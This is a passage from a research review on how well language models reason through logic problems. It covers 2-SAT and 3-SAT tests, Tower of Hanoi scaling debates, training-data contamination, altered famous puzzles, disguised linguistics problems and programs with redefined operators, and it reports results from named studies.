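Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and v is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version. A negative b means new versions are harder than originals from the same template. Długosz and colleagues recalculated b on 2,000 random resamples of the templates to see how much it depended on the choice of templates. The change in performance was statistically significant for 8 of the 20 models.

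They also found that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers, contrary to what the original paper had said. They measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each problem. For example, a problem containing 5, 40 and 200 scores 0.7 + 1.6 + 2.3 = 4.6. When they included this measure in the statistical model, the difference between old and new versions was no longer significant for four of the eight language models. For one of these four, phi-2, the difference also vanished when the prompt asked for Python code and a computer did the arithmetic. Phi-2 apparently had more trouble calculating with the new numbers, but not with working out what to calculate.

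The re-evaluation weakens the 2024 conclusion but doesn't show that there was no effect. Eight of the 20 models had significant results, compared with about one expected by chance at the 5% level, although Długosz and colleagues didn't adjust for the number of models tested. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, they found no better explanation for the decline than reliance on patterns learned in training. For the models without significant results, 100 templates may have been too few to detect a small drop. All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters and date from the period of the original study, so neither the first result nor its correction can be assumed to hold for current reasoning models.

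## Larger problems and different logical structures

Rewording a problem leaves the amount of reasoning roughly the same, but researchers can also make the problem larger or change its logical structure. A general method for following chains of "if" statements works whether a chain has 5 statements or 50, and whether or not it branches or loops back. A model that mainly recognises familiar cases should do well on the sizes and structures common in its training data and badly on others.

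But a model with a sound method also has more chances to make a mistake on a larger problem. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting all T steps right is p^T. At 99% accuracy per step, this chance is 61% for 50 steps and 8% for 255. Output limits and long prompts add to the difficulty, so a drop in accuracy on large problems is weak evidence that a model lacks a sound method. Changing a problem's logical structure while keeping its length fixed is a more informative test.

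### 2-SAT and the implication graph

Satisfiability (SAT) problems allow this kind of control. In 2-SAT, each clause joins two statements with "or", and the question is whether all the clauses can be true together. A clause "p or q" is equivalent to two implications: if p is false, q must be true, and if q is false, p must be true. The table shows five rules for a party, where A means that Ann comes, B that Ben comes, and so on.

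| Rule | Clause | Implications |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stays away or Ben comes | ¬A ∨ B | A → B and ¬B → ¬A |
| Ben stays away or Cara comes | ¬B ∨ C | B → C and ¬C → ¬B |
| Cara stays away or Ann stays away | ¬C ∨ ¬A | C → ¬A and A → ¬C |
| Ann comes or Dan comes | A ∨ D | ¬A → D and ¬D → A |
| Dan stays away or Ann comes | ¬D ∨ A | D → A and ¬A → ¬D |

The top three rules give the chain A → B → C → ¬A, so Ann can't come, because her coming would imply that she stays away. These three rules are still consistent, since they all hold if everyone stays at home. The last two rules add the chain ¬A → D → A, which means Ann can't stay away either, so no guest list satisfies all the rules.

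The implication graph has one point for each statement and another for its denial, connected by all these arrows. A 2-SAT problem is unsatisfiable exactly when, for some x, the graph has a path from x to not-x and another from not-x to x. Together, these paths rule out both values of x. If no statement has both paths, we can find a solution by taking any undecided statement x, choosing one of x and not-x that doesn't lead to its own denial, accepting everything that follows from it, and repeating until every statement is decided.

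This procedure never produces a clash because every arrow A → B is paired with an arrow ¬B → ¬A. Suppose x led to both y and ¬y. The path from x to ¬y would have a matching path from y to ¬x, so x would lead through y to ¬x, and the procedure would not have chosen x. The paired arrows also prevent clashes with anything accepted earlier.

A computer can decide 2-SAT in time proportional to the length of the problem. A satisfying assignment proves that the problem is satisfiable, the two paths prove that it isn't, and both proofs are easy to check.

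### Five structures at the same length

For *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) built five generators of 2-SAT problems. In the slides for their talk at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, they explain that they chose 2-SAT because its computational difficulty can't explain a failure.

| Generator | Structure | Satisfiable? |
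|---|---|---|
| ImplicationCycle | A path from x to not-x and another back, as in the party example | No |
| EquivalenceCore | Some free statements, and others that must each match or oppose one of them | Yes |
| Backbone | Pairs of clauses that force a value, such as "x or a" with "x or not-a", plus clauses that all favour the same value | Yes |
| MonoBridge | One group of clauses that favours "true", another that favours "false", and a single clause linking them | Yes |
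| Symmetry | A problem together with a copy of it under new names | Same as the original |

The main results cover six open reasoning models and Llama 3.3 70B, a conventional model, on all the generators except Symmetry. The models had between 14 and 120 billion parameters and were not the strongest of 2026. For each type and size of problem, the researchers generated 10 formulas and worded each one six ways, giving 60 prompts. The models had to say whether the problem was satisfiable and, if so, give a satisfying assignment. A program checked the assignment separately from the verdict.

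For each of four models, the table shows the percentage of correct verdicts before the slash and the percentage of valid assignments after it. ImplicationCycle problems have no valid assignment.

| Problem and number of clauses | Llama 3.3 70B | QwQ-32B | Qwen3-Next 80B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImplicationCycle, 20 | 18 | 65 | 97 | 93 |
| ImplicationCycle, 50 | 12 | 40 | 82 | 57 |
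| ImplicationCycle, 100 | 20 | 45 | 77 | 40 |
| EquivalenceCore, 10 | 100 / 2 | 100 / 87 | 100 / 92 | 100 / 83 |
| EquivalenceCore, 50 | 93 / 0 | 83 / 2 | 98 / 8 | 100 / 8 |
| Backbone, 50 | 98 / 72 | 98 / 77 | 100 / 77 | 100 / 98 |
| Backbone, 100 | 100 / 50 | 93 / 50 | 98 / 73 | 100 / 83 |
| MonoBridge, 50 | 98 / 13 | 97 / 58 | 100 / 62 | 100 / 83 |
| MonoBridge, 200 | 98 / 0 | 83 / 0 | 93 / 17 | 73 / 23 |

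On problems with 50 clauses, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave valid assignments for 98% of the Backbone problems but only 8% of the EquivalenceCore problems, so the number of clauses alone can't explain the difference.

The reasoning models' advantage also depended on the problem's logical structure. On 10-clause EquivalenceCore problems, all six reasoning models gave valid assignments at least 80% of the time, compared with 1.7% for Llama. On 100-clause Backbone problems, Llama matched QwQ-32B at 50% and beat three other reasoning models. The models differ in many ways besides reasoning training, but this pattern doesn't look like a uniform improvement in deduction.

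### Correct verdicts without valid assignments

GPT-OSS-120B correctly called every 50-clause EquivalenceCore problem satisfiable, but gave a valid assignment for only 5 of the 60 prompts (8.3%). Its perfect verdict score is weak evidence that it solved them, because a model that always answered "satisfiable" would get the same score. Llama came close to doing that, wrongly calling 88.3% of the ImplicationCycle problems satisfiable. GPT-OSS-120B made the same error on 26.4% of them overall and 43.3% of those with 50 clauses. Its verdicts therefore carried some information, but it was biased towards "satisfiable" on longer problems.

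A model may reach a correct verdict by reasoning rather than guessing, even if it fails to give a valid assignment. For example, it could infer that an EquivalenceCore problem has no contradictions because the problem only ties statements to free ones, then make a mistake when writing out the values.

One wrong value makes the whole assignment invalid, so such mistakes matter more in larger problems. EquivalenceCore uses two clauses for each dependent statement, so a 50-clause problem has about 25 of these statements. If a model set each value correctly with probability q, independently of the others, it would produce a valid assignment with probability q^25. GPT-OSS-120B's 8.3% on these problems corresponds to a q of about 0.91, and its 83.3% on 10-clause problems, which have 5 dependent statements, corresponds to about 0.96. Under these simple assumptions, accuracy per statement declined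 only a little, and most of the drop in valid assignments came from having more values to get right.

Getting one value in ten wrong is still a high error rate for a task that mostly requires copying or reversing values. The models had to list every value in JSON, so some of the invalid assignments may also have had missing or misnamed entries. The study doesn't report how many failed for that reason. GPT-OSS-120B never reached the output limit, so the limit doesn't explain its failures.

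The output limit matters more for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a smaller Microsoft model. It got none of the 50-clause ImplicationCycle verdicts right, but 30.5% of its responses across the study exceeded the 16,384-token limit, and the researchers scored those as wrong.

### Clause order, irrelevant clauses and stories

Es-sebbani and colleagues further varied the problems' structure and presentation, mostly testing four of the reasoning models. EquivalenceCore became harder as the share of free statements rose. MonoBridge was hardest when its two groups of clauses were about equal in size, possibly because when one group is larger, a model can usually solve the problem by giving most statements the value that satisfies that group. The position of the linking clause in the list made no significant difference. The researchers suggest, based on the models' written reasoning, that many models treat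 the clauses as an unordered set.

Putting all the clauses in a random order, instead of the order in which the generator wrote them, did change performance on all four types of problem. Performance fell on Backbone, where related clauses had started out next to each other, but rose on EquivalenceCore. Es-sebbani and colleagues suggest that neighbouring clauses in EquivalenceCore can lead a model to settle too early on a wrong pattern. Jiang and Zhai found that reshuffling had almost no effect in their ordering problems, but they compared one random order with another.

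Adding irrelevant clauses about new statements without changing the rest of the problem made EquivalenceCore, Backbone and MonoBridge problems harder. But EquivalenceCore problems with 20 relevant and 30 irrelevant clauses could be easier than those with 50 relevant clauses. Difficulty therefore depended on the amount of connected structure as well as the length of the text.

Another test doubled a 50-clause Backbone problem by adding a copy of it under new names. A solver that detected the repetition could reuse its first solution. The doubled problem was about as hard for the models as one with 100 different clauses, and their written reasoning rarely referred to the repetition.

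Changing the wording had little effect as long as each clause kept a fixed sentence pattern. The models did about equally well on all six templates, which presented the problems as abstract logic, letters passed between people, team assignments, party guests, lighting rules or door locks. This was true even of the team version, which left out the words "or both" that most of the others included.

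Accuracy fell by about 25 points when a language model turned each clause into a short passage of a spy, heist or detective story, with detective stories the hardest. Es-sebbani and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to difficulty extracting the clauses from the text, the stage Jiang and Zhai call reasoning to an interpretation. The stories were also much longer, with two or three sentences per clause.

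Some of the stories may have changed the logic. An automatic check identified the two people or objects in each passage and whether the passage described each one positively or negatively. It accepted 95.4% of the passages at the first attempt. But it didn't test whether the passage expressed "at least one of these is true", so it could have accepted a passage that seemed to say that both were true, or exactly one. Some of the 25 points may therefore come from problems whose correct answer had changed.

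### 3-SAT and the risk of one-sided answers

Stronger models have done better on 2-SAT. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026), GPT-5 performed well up to 50 variables, the largest size tested, while Claude Opus 4 failed almost completely beyond 10. The test used pairs of nearly identical formulas, one unsatisfiable and the other made satisfiable by a small edit, such as changing x to not-x in one clause. A model got credit only if it judged both formulas correctly. Random guessing scores 25% on this measure, and always answering "satisfiable" scores zero, though it would score 50% on ordinary accuracy.

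Zhang and colleagues also tested 3-SAT, in which each clause joins three statements with "or". If one statement in a clause is false, either of the other two could still make the clause true, so a solver may have to try several possibilities instead of following a chain. No known algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem in polynomial time, but that result is about how worst-case solving time grows with formula length, so it is little help in judging how hard a formula with 25 variables is.

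At 25 variables, GPT-5 judged both members of a pair correctly 79% of the time, while conventional models mostly scored below 20%. At 50 variables, GPT-5 scored 35%, but only about 20% of its runs finished before timing out. Counting every timeout as an error would have capped the score at about 20%, so the 35% must exclude at least some unfinished runs. The score is based on few completed pairs, and it reflects both that GPT-5 usually didn't finish and that it was often wrong when it did.

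GPT-5's paired score fell from 79% to about 27% when the researchers translated the 25-variable formulas into vertex cover problems, even though the translation preserves the answer. In vertex cover, the task is to choose a limited number of points in a graph so that every line touches at least one of them. Size may explain part of the drop, because the usual translation needs two points for each variable and three for each clause, which turns 25 variables and 90 clauses into a graph with 320 points.

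Without paired problems, a formula's density (its number of clauses per variable) can make a model's accuracy misleading. Random 3-SAT formulas go from nearly always satisfiable to nearly always unsatisfiable as density rises past about 4.26, where the problems are also hardest for standard solvers. Most of the models in the study by Zhang and colleagues had high accuracy at low densities and close to 0% at high ones, because they kept answering "satisfiable".

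Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, separated density from difficulty by comparing two families of unsatisfiable formulas with nearly the same density. One needs exponentially long proofs in resolution, the proof method behind standard SAT solvers, while the other has short proofs. On average, a solver ran into up to 51 times as many dead ends on the hard family. Llama 3.3 was 20 points more accurate on the easy family, but Llama 4 was 32 points less accurate on it. A formula's difficulty for a solver evidently didn't determine its difficulty for these models.

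Verma also found that Llama 3.3 seemed to recognize standard pigeonhole formulas. These formulas state that each of n + 1 pigeons has its own hole among n holes, which is impossible. Llama 3.3 judged all five standard versions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 6.7% after Verma renumbered the variables and shuffled the clauses. It also wrongly called 18.8% of satisfiable lookalikes impossible, compared with 2.1% of comparable random formulas. However, Llama 3.3 is a conventional model. Verma left the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b out of the main comparison because it gave no readable verdict on 78% of the problems.

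In 2025, Lin and colleagues introduced ZebraLogic, the puzzle set that Lee and colleagues used to study answer formats, to test how well language models reason as logic puzzles get larger. If a puzzle has N houses and M kinds of attribute, and each value belongs to exactly one house, there are (N!)^M ways to fill in the grid, which is 216 for three houses and three attributes but about 10^17 for six of each. They found that accuracy fell steeply as the puzzles grew, for both reasoning and conventional models, though reasoning models could handle larger ones. These results are for models from early 2025. Larger grids also need more clues, so the puzzles separate the size of the search from the length of the text less cleanly than the 2-SAT generators do.

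### *The Illusion of Thinking* and its critics

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, makes the best-known argument that reasoning models fail on larger problems. It tests models on four puzzles whose size can be controlled. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves: 31 for 5 disks, 255 for 8 and 1,023 for 10. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.

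Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. On small puzzles, the versions without extended reasoning did as well or better. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones every model's accuracy fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less, though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed generalizable problem-solving abilities.

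In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the Apple paper's tests were at fault. Some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible because they had six or more pairs and a boat for three, and a model that correctly said so got no credit. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticises the use of unsolvable puzzles. The Alignment Forum post *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* argues more broadly that the Apple paper ignored mundane explanations.

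Lawsen also pointed to the length of the answers. At about 10 tokens per move, a complete Tower of Hanoi solution needs

10 × (2^N − 1) tokens

A limit of 64,000 tokens therefore allows 12 disks but not 13. Some models stopped partway and wrote that they were doing so to keep the answer from getting too long. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded, although there were only a few trials.

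The revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* leaves out the impossible crossings and Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. It also answers the point about length well. The models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks, though listing the moves for 8 disks takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the failures came well before the calculated limits, and suggests that models cut their answers short anyway. But in the 8-disk puzzles, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 moves. Cutting answers short might explain an incomplete list, but not such an early error.

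Accumulated errors explain part of the decline, but probably not all of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with 5 disks. If that means it solved 95% of those puzzles, it got about 99.8% of individual moves right. At that rate, it would solve the 8-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, about two-thirds of the time, but its solutions were almost always wrong. Either its errors became more frequent as the puzzle grew, or it worked in a different way.

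A model asked for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi could have remembered one, because the recursive solution is a standard programming exercise. Writing the program shows that the model can state the method, but not that it can carry the method out by listing the moves. A person who knows how to do long division might also make a mistake somewhere in a thousand steps of it.

Solution length explains the failures on River Crossing less well. With three pairs, the solution takes 11 moves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually made a mistake by about the fourth. Six people and a boat can be arranged on two banks in at most 2^7 = 128 ways, many of which break the rules. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models had seen few examples of this puzzle in training. Lawsen argues that each step of the Tower of Hanoi is easy because there is almost no choice of move, while other puzzles require a search.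 Both explanations fit the results, and the experiment can't distinguish between them because the researchers didn't control the training data.

### What later tests add

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) separates the length of the answer from the size of the puzzle. Every puzzle had 10 disks, and the models had to list only the first c moves. The disks had random labels to keep the models from recalling a memorised solution, and the prompt gave an explicit rule for choosing each disk. The position of the last 1 in the binary move number, counting from the right, determines which disk to move. Move 12 is 1100, for example, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew. The models did not have to discover a plan and the number of disks never changed, so the length of the procedure was enough to cause the collapse.

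Newer models have also failed on larger puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but fell sharply, often by more than 50%, beyond a size that varied by puzzle. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and improvement on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others.

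Utsho and colleagues interpret the sharp falls as a sign of brittle pattern matching, because they expect genuine reasoning to decline gradually. Their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi contradicts this expectation. If each move is right with probability p, the chance of success is

p^(2^N − 1)

If p stays at 99.5% per move, the chance of solving the puzzle without an error is 86% with 5 disks, 28% with 8 and less than 1% with 10. Even a solver with constant accuracy per move would show a sudden collapse, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The fact that success on one puzzle doesn't carry over to others is better evidence for their view.

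If models fail mainly because they make slips over many steps, letting them write and run programs should largely prevent those failures. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let ten recent models do this and required proofs that a program could check. In 36 of the 100 tasks, the model had to find an answer and submit a witness for it. GPT-5.6 Sol completed an average of 25.0 of these over three runs, and GPT-5.6 Terra completed 19.7. These figures aren't success rates for ordinary problems, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one weaker model had failed and that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete within ten minutes when given a reference solution.

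Another 40 tasks required several rounds of exchange with the checking program. Shu and colleagues found practical errors, such as breaking the rules of the exchange or misusing tools, in 17.5% of Sol's attempts and 45.0% of Terra's. Sol found the right method in 8 of the tasks it failed, and Terra in 7.

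## Overlap between logic tests and training data

How much a correct answer shows about a model depends partly on how closely the problem resembles the training data. In one logic puzzle, for example, everyone on an island is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Ava says, "Ben is a knave." Ben says, "Ava and I are the same kind." If Ben is a knight, his statement is true, so Ava is also a knight. If he is a knave, his statement is false, so Ava differs from him and is a knight. Ava is a knight in both cases, so her statement is true and Ben is a knave.

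The table shows four degrees to which this puzzle could overlap with a model's training data.

| Overlap | What the model met in training | What could produce a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same item | This puzzle about Ava and Ben | Remembering the answer |
| Same template | The same two statements with other names | Remembering the answer and changing the names |
| Same problem generator | Many other combinations of statements by knights and knaves | Methods and shortcuts that work on such puzzles |
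| Same kind of logic | Different problems that turn on "and", "or" and "not" | Rules of inference that apply to all of them |

*Contamination* usually means overlap of the first or second degree. Testing on new puzzles from a familiar generator avoids such overlap, but a model can still pass with a narrow skill. *Sequential Beats Joint* (2026) describes training on 20,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles with six islanders each. A newly generated puzzle is very unlikely to be among them, and a random guess has a 1 in 64 chance of getting all six islanders right. A model that regularly solves new puzzles therefore isn't remembering answers or guessing. But it may have learned that whenever someone says "X and I are the same kind", X is a knight. This shortcut is logically sound and works with any names, but it doesn't help with other kinds of logic problem, such as those about the rules for a party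 or whether Zindle is uffish.

Success on larger puzzles from the same generator is only slightly stronger evidence of general reasoning. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) trains a model on Zebra puzzles, the type that ZebraLogic uses. The largest training puzzles have seven people and six attributes, which allows about 10^22 ways to fill the grid. The test includes new puzzles of that size and some with a seventh attribute. Success on the larger ones would show that the skill extends beyond the sizes in training, but the kinds of clue would still be familiar.

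### Logic puzzles in published training data

Some developers of open models have disclosed the logic problems they used in training. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 15,000 logic questions for reinforcement learning, including Zebra puzzles, ciphers and the 24 game, in which the player combines numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In a separate fine-tuning stage, DeepSeek also used 10,395 logic examples, about 1.3% of the total. It took these from public textbooks and online repositories, where many well-known puzzles also appear.

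*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a 106-billion-parameter open model from the company Prime Intellect. Its reinforcement learning covered 29 kinds of logic task, including Boolean expressions, Sudoku, crosswords and Minesweeper.

Other researchers use public collections of tasks. *SynLogic* (2025) provides 35 kinds of logic task for training, and the Reasoning Gym library has generators for about 100 kinds of reasoning task. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports a training run on 37,000 puzzles from 96 of the Reasoning Gym tasks, with 9,600 more puzzles from the same tasks for validation. *ReSyn* (2026) notes that such collections are used for both training and evaluation.

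Published tests also become training data. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) split ZebraLogic's 1,000 puzzles into 250 for training, 50 for validation and 700 for testing. This keeps the test items out of training, but a score on the 700 measures performance after training on puzzles from the same generator, so it isn't comparable with the score of a model that has never seen a Zebra puzzle.

Several puzzle types appear both in disclosed training data and in reasoning tests. Two of these tests are *KOR-Bench* (2024), which is designed to measure reasoning independently of prior knowledge, and *NOLLI* (2026), a collection of puzzles in English and Korean.

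| Puzzle type | Training data that includes it | Tests that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles | *DeepSeek-R1* | ZebraLogic |
| 24 game | *DeepSeek-R1*, *SynLogic* | *KOR-Bench* |
| Ciphers | *DeepSeek-R1*, *SynLogic* | *KOR-Bench*, *NOLLI* |
| Sudoku | Senghaas and colleagues, *SynLogic* | *KOR-Bench*, *NOLLI* |
| Minesweeper | Senghaas and colleagues | *NOLLI* |

A test and a model's training data can include the same type of puzzle without using the same generator. The ciphers in *KOR-Bench*, for example, have altered substitution tables and steps, so a model has to follow the stated rules. The evidence of overlap is even weaker for *LogicSkills* and ProofGrid, because the puzzle types that developers name are mostly games and constraint puzzles, not countermodels or formal proofs. At most, this shows that the training data and the tests involve the same kind of logic.

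Researchers also disagree in practice about how different a test must be from the training data. *SAT-RL* (2026) describes a model that trained on puzzles made from logical formulas, after a warm-up on tasks such as the travelling salesman problem. The paper calls a collection that includes tic-tac-toe and the 24 game "out-of-distribution". The generators differ, but both sets consist of artificial puzzles whose answers a program can check.

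OpenAI, Google and Anthropic didn't disclose whether o3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude 3.7 Sonnet practised logic puzzles in training, or which types and how many. They probably used some, since smaller developers found such puzzles useful and programs can generate them easily, but this is a guess. OpenAI's o3 may have had a great deal of practice on similar exercises before it achieved its near-perfect countermodel score, or none.

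### Famous puzzles made easy

When the training data are secret, researchers can test for memorization with problems whose stated facts lead to a different answer from the memorized one. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) took 97 well-known puzzles from the internet and made each one trivial with small edits. They called the results "unpuzzles".

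One of the originals has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't, because each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the other by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. For every chameleon to end up maroon, the purple and yellow counts must both reach 0, so their difference must start as a multiple of 3. The same holds for the other colours, but the starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, none of which is a multiple of 3.

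The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple one can now meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all 47 are maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes without mentioning this obvious pairing. Instead, it worked through the original argument about remainders and found that it no longer led to a contradiction.

Malek and colleagues also had models rewrite 64 of the unpuzzles in a new setting, such as one with football fans instead of chameleons, and then checked the results. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

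| Model | Original (97) | Unpuzzle (97) | Original (64) | Unpuzzle (64) | New setting (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

On the full set, every model did worse on the easy versions, called unpuzzles, than on the original puzzles. The models' written solutions suggest that memory was a major cause. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 36 unpuzzles wrong, and in 30 of those the annotators found assumptions or steps that belonged to the original puzzle. In 20 of them, the model gave almost exactly the original solution. The annotators didn't classify o3's solutions because it often gave only a final answer, but its wrong answers were usually correct for the original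 puzzles.

Moving the unpuzzles to a new setting raised every model's score, by 5 points for o3 (only about three puzzles) and 19 points for GPT-4o. This is further evidence that the familiar wording had caused errors, though the rewriting may also have made some questions clearer.

The evidence that memory misled o3 is weaker than for the other models, because o3 lost 13 points on the full set but none on the 64-puzzle subset. The two sets of scores can't come from the same marking of the same answers. o3 got about 85 of the original puzzles right on the full set and about 47 on the subset, which would leave 38 correct answers among the other 33 puzzles. People marked the full set by hand, whereas Malek and colleagues chose the subset so that a program could mark it, so stricter marking by the program may explain the mismatch.

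The unpuzzle results are evidence against the idea that reasoning models improved simply by memorising more famous puzzles. If they had, their advantage should shrink or reverse on the unpuzzles, where the memorised answer is wrong. Instead, o1 led GPT-4o by 11 points on the original puzzles and by 40 on the unpuzzles. Reasoning models still sometimes gave the memorised answer, but they were better than GPT-4o at answering the question as written.

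### Linguistics problems in a disguised spelling

In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to make memory useless instead of misleading. They used 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. A typical problem gives phrases in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and translate new phrases. This mostly requires inferring rules from examples, not formal deduction, but it makes knowledge unusually easy to separate from reasoning. For example, a model that already knows Welsh can translate into Welsh without working out the rules.

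Khouja and colleagues therefore changed the spelling of each language, following rules they wrote for each problem to preserve its patterns. Turkish, for example, has a suffix meaning "without" whose vowel depends on the vowel before it, as in *evsiz* (homeless) and *tuzsuz* (without salt). Swapping *e* with *o* and *i* with *u* turns these into *ovsuz* and *tizsiz*. The suffix still changes regularly, but knowing Turkish no longer helps much. The test has 6,995 questions, including the originals and versions with up to six new spellings per problem. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample and confirmed that the same steps still solved the problems.

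The top score fell from about 59% on the original spellings to 48%, achieved by GPT-5, on the new ones. Accuracy fell most on problems in widely spoken languages, with average drops across models of 57 to 59 points for Japanese, Finnish and Italian.

Memorised answers can't explain all of the drop in scores. Khouja and colleagues also tested some of the models on five problems from the 2025 competition that had not yet appeared online, and the new spellings lowered scores by a similar amount. The new spellings seem to have removed the benefit of training on the languages, as well as any benefit of training on the problems themselves.

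Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini still scored higher with more reasoning when new spellings disguised the problems. Claude scored 44% with thinking on and 30% with it off, and o3-mini scored 31% at high reasoning effort and 13% at low.

Unfamiliar spelling could also make a problem harder for someone who doesn't know the language. To test this, Khouja and colleagues gave each of 172 people one of six easier problems, in either the original or a new spelling. The new spelling lowered their scores by 5.7 points. On the same six problems, it lowered the models' scores by 8.6 points on average, and the reasoning models' scores by 5.8. Reasoning models lost about as much as people did, though the human figure is imprecise. If equal numbers of people saw each spelling and individual scores had a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of error would be about 9 points.

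The new spellings may also have lowered scores by breaking words into unhelpful tokens. Khouja and colleagues tested this on Aya-23-35B, a multilingual model, which scored 8.7% on the original spellings and 5.0% on the new ones. Putting a dash between every two letters raised neither score, which they took as evidence against this explanation. But the dashes reduced the gap from 3.7 points to 0.6, because the score on the original spellings fell. The model's scores are too low for this test to show whether the explanation is right.

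Khouja and colleagues also calculated a stricter score that counts only the spelling on which a model did worst, and GPT-5 scored 29%. They took such results as a sign that reasoning is brittle, but the lowest of several scores would be below average even if a model's errors were random. As with Jiang and Zhai's reworded problems, repeating identical prompts would show how much of the inconsistency comes from the spelling.

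### Familiar symbols with new meanings

Formal rules can conflict with learned habits even more directly. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models short programs in a simplified version of C, with a complete set of formal rules for running them, and asked for the final value of every variable.

In one version, the rules swapped the meanings of common operators, so that "+" meant subtraction, "<" meant "greater than" and "and" meant "or". Another version kept the usual operations but wrote them with characters from Caucasian Albanian, an ancient script that is rare in training data. If unfamiliarity were the main difficulty, the unfamiliar script should cause at least as many errors as the swapped operators.

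The table shows the percentage of programs for which each model gave the correct final values. Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the rules in two standard notations, K semantics and small-step semantics, and the scores appear in that order.

| Model | Usual meanings | Exchanged meanings | New characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, asked to reason step by step | 75 / 77 | 3 / 2 | 56 / 48 |
| QwQ-32B | 98 / 98 | 71 / 7 | 82 / 86 |
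| o3-mini | 100 / 100 | 41 / 63 | 84 / 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 / 100 | 79 / 79 | 94 / 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 / 99 | 97 / 98 | 94 / 100 |

Every model except Gemini did much worse with the exchanged meanings than with the new characters. This suggests that the models' tendency to use the usual meanings interfered with applying the rules in the prompt. Llama's score of 2% or 3% is about what it would get by running the programs with the usual meanings. Difficulty reading the notation is an unlikely cause, because most of the models could match rules to their English descriptions almost perfectly.

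QwQ-32B's results complicate this account. When the operators' meanings were exchanged, it scored 71% with the rules written in one notation and 7% with the other, although the operators and programs were the same. Evidently it could use the new meanings instead of the usual ones, but how often it did so depended heavily on how the rules were written.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini were the newest models in the study, and Gemini's results show that a model can follow rules that contradict its training almost without error. But on computer-generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, Gemini scored 69% with the usual meanings and only 26% and 39% with the exchanged ones. Long programs give a model more chances to revert to the usual meanings.

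*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) reports a similar pattern after disguising the terms in the rules of 35 games. The models' accuracy in predicting a game's next five states fell only mildly, so having seen the games in training was probably not essential to their success. The most harmful disguise replaced the terms with ordinary dictionary words, whose real meanings could conflict with their roles in the game. This suggests caution about the renaming in LGMT, since the choice of new names can itself create difficulty.

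### What contamination checks can detect

Developers can search their training data for test items. This reliably finds exact copies but can miss translated or reworded items. Outsiders can't search the training data of closed models, so they have to look for signs of contamination in the models' answers.

One way to check for overlap is to remove information that the problem requires. When Khouja and colleagues deleted the essential context from the linguistics problems, GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions correctly, compared with 2% of the versions with new spellings. For example, it translated "A doctor went to Wales" into correct Welsh. This shows that the model was using something besides the prompt, but knowledge of Welsh is enough to explain the translation, even if the model had never seen the problem. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) proposes deleting individual examples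 from similar puzzles and recording which questions depend on them.

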